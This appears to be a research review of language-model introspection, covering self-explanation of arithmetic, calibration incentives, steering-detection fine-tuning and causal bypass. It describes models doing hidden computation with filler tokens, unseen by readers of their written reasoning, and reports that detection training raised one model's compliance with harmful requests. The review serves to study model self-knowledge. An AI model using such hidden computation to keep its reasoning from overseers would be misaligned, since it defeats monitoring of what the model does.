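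Many texts explain addition this way, and hardly any describe a feature for sums near 92, so the simplest explanation of the report is that the model is imitating those texts. The real process may also be hard to put into words, as in the line-breaking experiment, where the model's stated character count was separate from the count that controlled its line breaks. The model may also be explaining how to add rather than describing what it did. Users who ask how to add two numbers usually want the school method, so training rewards giving it.

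Anthropic's researchers also found a case where the same model's explanation matched its computation. When asked for five times the square root of 0.64, rounded down, the model correctly named the intermediate steps it had used. On its own, this is weak evidence of introspection, because the model's actual steps were the textbook steps. A model that always recited the textbook method would also describe its square-root calculation correctly and its addition incorrectly, as this model did. A better test would use problems that the model solves in an unusual but describable way.

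The same Anthropic paper describes a mechanism that responds to something like the limits of what the model knows. When a question is about a person, features that favour declining to answer are active by default. If the name is familiar, features for known entities suppress these features, and the model answers. This can happen even when the model lacks the particular fact, and the model may then invent an answer. This mechanism resembles the gates in Gemma, where a default "no" persists until other features weaken it.

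Unlike the model's account of addition, this familiarity signal affects what the model does in ordinary conversations. A refusal such as "I don't know who that is" can be accurate and have the right internal cause. But familiarity is a property of the name as well as a sign of what the model knows, and a mechanism that only checks for familiarity need not represent that knowledge as the model's own. The invented answers suggest that the mechanism often does not distinguish recognising a name from knowing the answer.

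Binder and colleagues count a model's prediction of whether it will answer a question correctly as another form of self-prediction, which can likewise be compared with an outsider's prediction. They cite earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues, who trained models about as capable as GPT-3 to predict which questions they could answer. The results were mixed, but the models mostly predicted their own accuracy better than other models trained to predict it. If current models also have this advantage over near-copies of themselves, that would be better evidence of access to ordinary internal states than a correct explanation of a square root.

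## Training models to report their own states

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text that other people wrote. A sentence such as "I had a sinking feeling" describes the narrator's feeling, so reporting its own states would not help the model predict it. A question such as "Why did you write that?" rarely concerns the model's own choices, because nearly all the earlier text came from someone else. Pretraining may therefore not teach the model to use its earlier states in self-reports, even though the architecture allows it. Pretraining can even favour false reports. A model that adds 36 and 59 by making parallel estimates predicts human explanations better if it describes carrying the 1.

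Whether people expect training to produce introspection affects how they read ambiguous evidence. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated existing concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models and judged the results "fairly messy". Shiller does not assume that current training is likely to produce introspection, and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent success and generally undermine the case for introspection. A reader who did expect training to produce it could reasonably see the same results as stronger evidence.

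Post-training gives some grounds for that expectation, because the model now learns from its own answers. Suppose a developer asks for a confidence $p$ with each answer and gives the reward

$$R = -(p - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 0.6 loses 0.24 per question on average. Now suppose an internal signal splits the questions into two halves, one that the model gets right 90 per cent of the time and one that it gets right 30 per cent of the time. Stating 0.9 and 0.3 lowers the average loss to 0.15, so training rewards the model for reading the signal. Preference training can have a similar effect if people prefer an admission of ignorance to a confident error. Detection of injected concepts did appear with preference training in OLMo, although pairs about code alone also produced some of it.

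This incentive, however, rewards only access to states that predict mistakes, which would not help a model describe its plan for the end of a line. If the question itself predicts mistakes equally well, for instance because it mentions an obscure name, the model can earn the same reward without using any information about its own states.

### What a transformer can compute and what it learns

A model may also lack an ability because its training did not teach it. In the standard example, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The models did much better on long lists when a row of dots came between the question and the answer. The dots contain no information, but they give the network extra positions at which to work on the problem in parallel. The models learned to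 use the dots only when the training data also included worked solutions whose steps could be done in parallel, rather than solutions in which each step built on the last.

Larger models have since learned to do this kind of hidden computation without such special training. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt found that recent models solved somewhat more math problems without written reasoning when the prompt contained filler or repeated the problem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing arithmetic while copying an unrelated sentence.

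A network may be able to compute something it has not learned to compute, so an ordinary model that fails to report a state might still learn to do so with suitable training. Success after such training is weak evidence about what ordinary models do when they describe themselves, because the training may have created the ability.

### Learning to notice steering

The first version of *Steering Awareness* appeared in November 2025 as *Training Introspective Behavior*. It reported that one fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model detected 85 per cent of injected concepts it had not seen in training, with no false positives in 60 trials. The current version covers seven models. Rivera and Africa trained each on 500 concepts, usually injecting the vector only at the prompt's last token, about two thirds of the way up the network. Half of the detection examples contained an injected concept that the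 model had to name. A quarter contained one concept while the prompt suggested another, an eighth contained random noise, and an eighth were unaltered.

They then tested the models on 121 new concepts:

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Also names the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
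| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No model gave a false positive in the main test. In a separate test of where in the prompt the injection occurs, Gemma had false positive rates of 4 to 6 per cent. When Rivera and Africa trained and tested Gemma with injections a quarter of the way up the network, it reported an injection in every trial that had none. The absence of false positives in the main test therefore depends on the set-up.

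In the position test, Gemma detected 88 per cent of injections at the first token of the prompt and 93 per cent at a middle token. Its reply starts after the prompt ends, so information about these injections must have reached the reply through attention.

Rivera and Africa explain why a model should be able to learn this. Let $\mu$ be the state that a prompt normally produces and $\Sigma$ a matrix that describes how states vary from prompt to prompt. If that variation has a bell-shaped distribution, the best detector for a vector $v$ in a state $h$ checks whether

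$$s = v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$$

exceeds a threshold. The score measures how far the state has moved along $v$, and gives less weight to directions in which states vary a lot anyway. Naming the concept would take one such score per concept. All of this is simple linear arithmetic, which fine-tuning could easily add to a network.

A set of learned scores cannot name a concept that was absent from training, however. When a trained model names 71 per cent of new concepts, it probably relies on links between concept vectors and words that it already had. The detection itself looks more like something the training added. Rivera and Africa made vectors for the same purpose by other methods, gave them the same length, and tested Gemma on them:

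| Method | Similarity to the training vectors | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect certain directions rather than a general sense that something is wrong. That is a fair reading, but the training partly determined the result, because some examples contained noise that the model was presumably supposed to reject, and reacting to any disturbance would have lowered its accuracy. Ferrara's fine-tuned Qwen, which made no errors on new directions, shows that training can also produce a broader detector.

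The original Gemma already transforms injected vectors almost as predictably as the trained one. A linear formula fitted to its layers predicts the result for new concepts with a cosine similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.83 after training. But the original model moves the vectors in a direction that does not trigger a report in the trained model. Rivera and Africa infer that training redirected an existing transformation toward a new output.

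The trained models do not use the detection for anything else. When a vector pushed them toward a wrong answer to a factual question, all five models tested gave that answer more often after training than before, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This is partly because strong steering makes the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stay fluent and give the answer the vector pushes them toward. Training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent and, even without steering, raised Qwen 2.5 32B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1 to 23 per cent.

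### Teaching small models to locate a change

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trains models to say where an injection is. The examples use the same ten-sentence prompt as the researchers' earlier test of Llama 3.1 8B, and the model learns to supply the number. Hahami and colleagues varied the layer and strength from example to example, then tested the models on 50 new concepts. They also tested the models on picking the stronger of two injections, a task absent from training. Averaged over all layers and strengths, the results were:

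| Model | Locating the sentence, before and after (chance 10%) | Picking the stronger, before and after (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% → 60.6% | 30.2% → 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% → 34.7% | 41.6% → 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% → 28.3% | 44.1% → 48.1% |

The smallest model gained the most from training, with its highest accuracy at locating injections across all settings rising from 15.4 per cent to 100 per cent. The two larger models had already reached 100 per cent at their best settings, so training mainly widened the range of layers and strengths at which they could locate injections. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by about two points for the 1B and 8B models, a much smaller loss than in *Steering Awareness*.

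The paper's main evidence for a general skill is the transfer to comparing injection strengths. In a version of the training that also asked for the concept's name, the 1B model's average score on this comparison rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and so would always naming the first sentence, because the experimenters gave each sentence the stronger injection in turn. On average, training therefore removed a tendency to choose the wrong sentence but left the model scoring only slightly above chance. The best single setting rose from 49.9 to 100 per cent, so some transfer occurred, though not reliably across layers and strengths.

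Training at varying layers worked far better than training at layer 3 alone, which left the 1B model at 28.2 per cent. Hahami and colleagues take this to mean that varied training produces a strategy that doesn't depend on the layer. But the varied training used the same six layers as the test, so it doesn't show transfer to new layers. Training at layer 3 alone gives a rough check, and it suggests that transfer is poor. A model would average 28.2 per cent over the six layers if it were always right at layer 3 and right about 14 per cent of the time at the others. Training with random noise instead of concept vectors also helped little (14.9 per cent for the 1B model, and no gain for the others).

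These trials can't measure a false positive rate, because every one contains an injection and the model completes an answer that already begins with "Yes". A model trained this way might name a sentence just as confidently when none had been altered.

### Explaining one's own computations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li, Carl Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models to describe what their internal features respond to, what changing certain activations would do, and which input words affected an answer. The reference answers came from standard interpretability methods. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds. A model generally explained itself better than a different model explained it, even when the other model was more capable.

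Li and colleagues attribute part of the success to privileged access. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel reply that such an advantage follows from the architecture. A model's layers already work with vectors in its own format, whereas another model must first learn to translate them. The advantage therefore would not show that the model has insight into its own states. The argument also applies to related methods that train a model to answer questions about an activation vector it is given, because reading a supplied vector is a different skill from finding the relevant state in one's own processing.

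This weakens the case for inferring a special inward-looking process from a model's advantage at explaining itself. The explanations can still be accurate and useful, and Singh and colleagues' other condition, privileged access, may still hold. Researchers could measure how much the format contributes by fine-tuning two copies of one model to behave differently. The copies would share almost the same format, so if each explained the other as well as it explained itself, the format would be enough to account for the advantage.

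Guo, Ruis and colleagues report a similar comparison in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained models to explain the predictions of similar models, and found that the explanations were often more faithful to the trained model's own current behaviour than to that of the model being explained. A model that only imitated its training examples would show the opposite. The effect occurred only while the target explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's own behaviour, even as that behaviour shifted during training. A plausible reason is that the model can then easily get nearly correct answers from its own computation, so training connects its explanations to that computation.

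Plunkett and colleagues got a broader improvement. They first trained models to make choices using random preferences for fictitious characters, then trained them on examples of accurate reports and tested them on other characters. The correlation between reported and actual preference weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 in GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 in GPT-4o-mini. For preferences the researchers had not trained, it rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, respectively. The models cannot have memorised these answers, so the training taught them something about reporting in general. They may have learned only what the question means and how to use the scale, which would let them report knowledge they already had.

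How far such training carries over is uncertain, because most studies use one narrow task, in which researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model acknowledges the hint only when it changed the answer. The LessWrong post *training models to predict and explain their in the wild* points out that this task has one known cause and one expected behaviour. By contrast, when a user asks why a model wrote insecure code, the possible causes are unlimited. According to the post, no known training in causal self-explanation has generalised to a genuinely new task.

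### Correlated signals and training on interventions

Training can also produce accurate reports that depend on the wrong information. According to Rubin and colleagues, *Interventional training reduces causal bypass in in-context introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's accurate report of an internal signal can rely on information that merely correlates with the signal, and that training on interventions reduces this reliance.

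A correlated signal usually changes together with the signal the model should report. For example, a model's internal measure of a sentence's cruelty normally rises and falls with the number of violent words in the sentence. The model can then report the measure correctly by reading the words instead, which is a causal bypass.

A simplified case shows why interventions help. Let $s$ be the signal to report and $c$ the correlated one, both with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The model learns to report $as + bc$. In ordinary examples, suppose that $c$ always equals $s$. In a share $q$ of the examples, the experimenters set $s$ independently by changing the activations, and leave $c$ alone. The average squared error of the report is then

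$$E = (1-q)(a+b-1)^2 + q\left[(a-1)^2 + b^2\right].$$

Without interventions, $q$ is 0 and any weights that add up to 1 give perfect reports. Training may produce $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$ because $c$ is easier to read, and no test on ordinary examples could distinguish these weights from the intended ones. On examples with an intervention, they give an error of $0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28$, which is worse than always reporting 0. For any $q$ above 0, only $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ give no error, so training pushes the model toward the intended signal.

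Intervening on the state $s$ breaks its correlation with signals that the intervention leaves unchanged, such as the words of the text. If the network computes $c$ from $s$, changing $s$ also changes $c$ and the two stay correlated. This matters less, because a report based on $c$ still depends on $s$. A harder problem arises if experimenters always change $s$ by adding the same kind of vector, because the model may learn to recognise the vector. Training on injected concepts already uses interventions, and the text never reveals the answer, yet the detector in *Steering Awareness* worked only for vectors close to the kind used in training. Varying the method of intervention as well as its content should help.

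The difference between stored self-knowledge and a report that depends on the model's current state matters most outside the training conditions. *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* argues that stored self-knowledge such as "I am risk-seeking" may be wrong in new contexts, because training cannot supply a correct description for every context. A report that depends on the state itself could stay accurate when the state changes.

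### Revealing an ability or installing a detector

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model's introspective ability came from fine-tuning. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* calls a model introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency" between its explanations and its mechanisms or behaviour, and a model could acquire that entirely through fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues restrict their experiments to models without such training, because fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. This restriction makes sense for studying what ordinary models already do.

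The less an intervention adds to a model, the stronger the evidence that the model already had the ability. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues made a Qwen model much more likely to report an injection by changing only the prompt, so whatever produced the difference must already have been in the weights. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and used the same one on every trial, which is nearly as good evidence. Adapters in every layer, trained on thousands of examples, could plausibly build a detector from scratch, especially since Rubin and colleagues found readable traces even in random networks. A useful control would be to give the same fine-tuning to a model at the start of pretraining. If it learned to locate injections almost as well as the finished model, the ability would depend little on anything learned in pretraining.

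A model trained to report injected concepts may have learned to report its internal states more generally, or only to detect one kind of vector. Testing it on new concepts cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a detector would pass too. The test has to use a kind of state that was left out of training. Researchers could train a model to locate injected concepts and then, without further training, ask it which of two features weighed more in a decision it had just made. In half of the trials, they would change that weight beforehand by a method other than concept injection. They would need unaltered trials to measure false positives, and a copy of the model trained for the same number of steps on questions about the text to control for practice with the format. A model that had learned only to detect injections should do no better than that copy.
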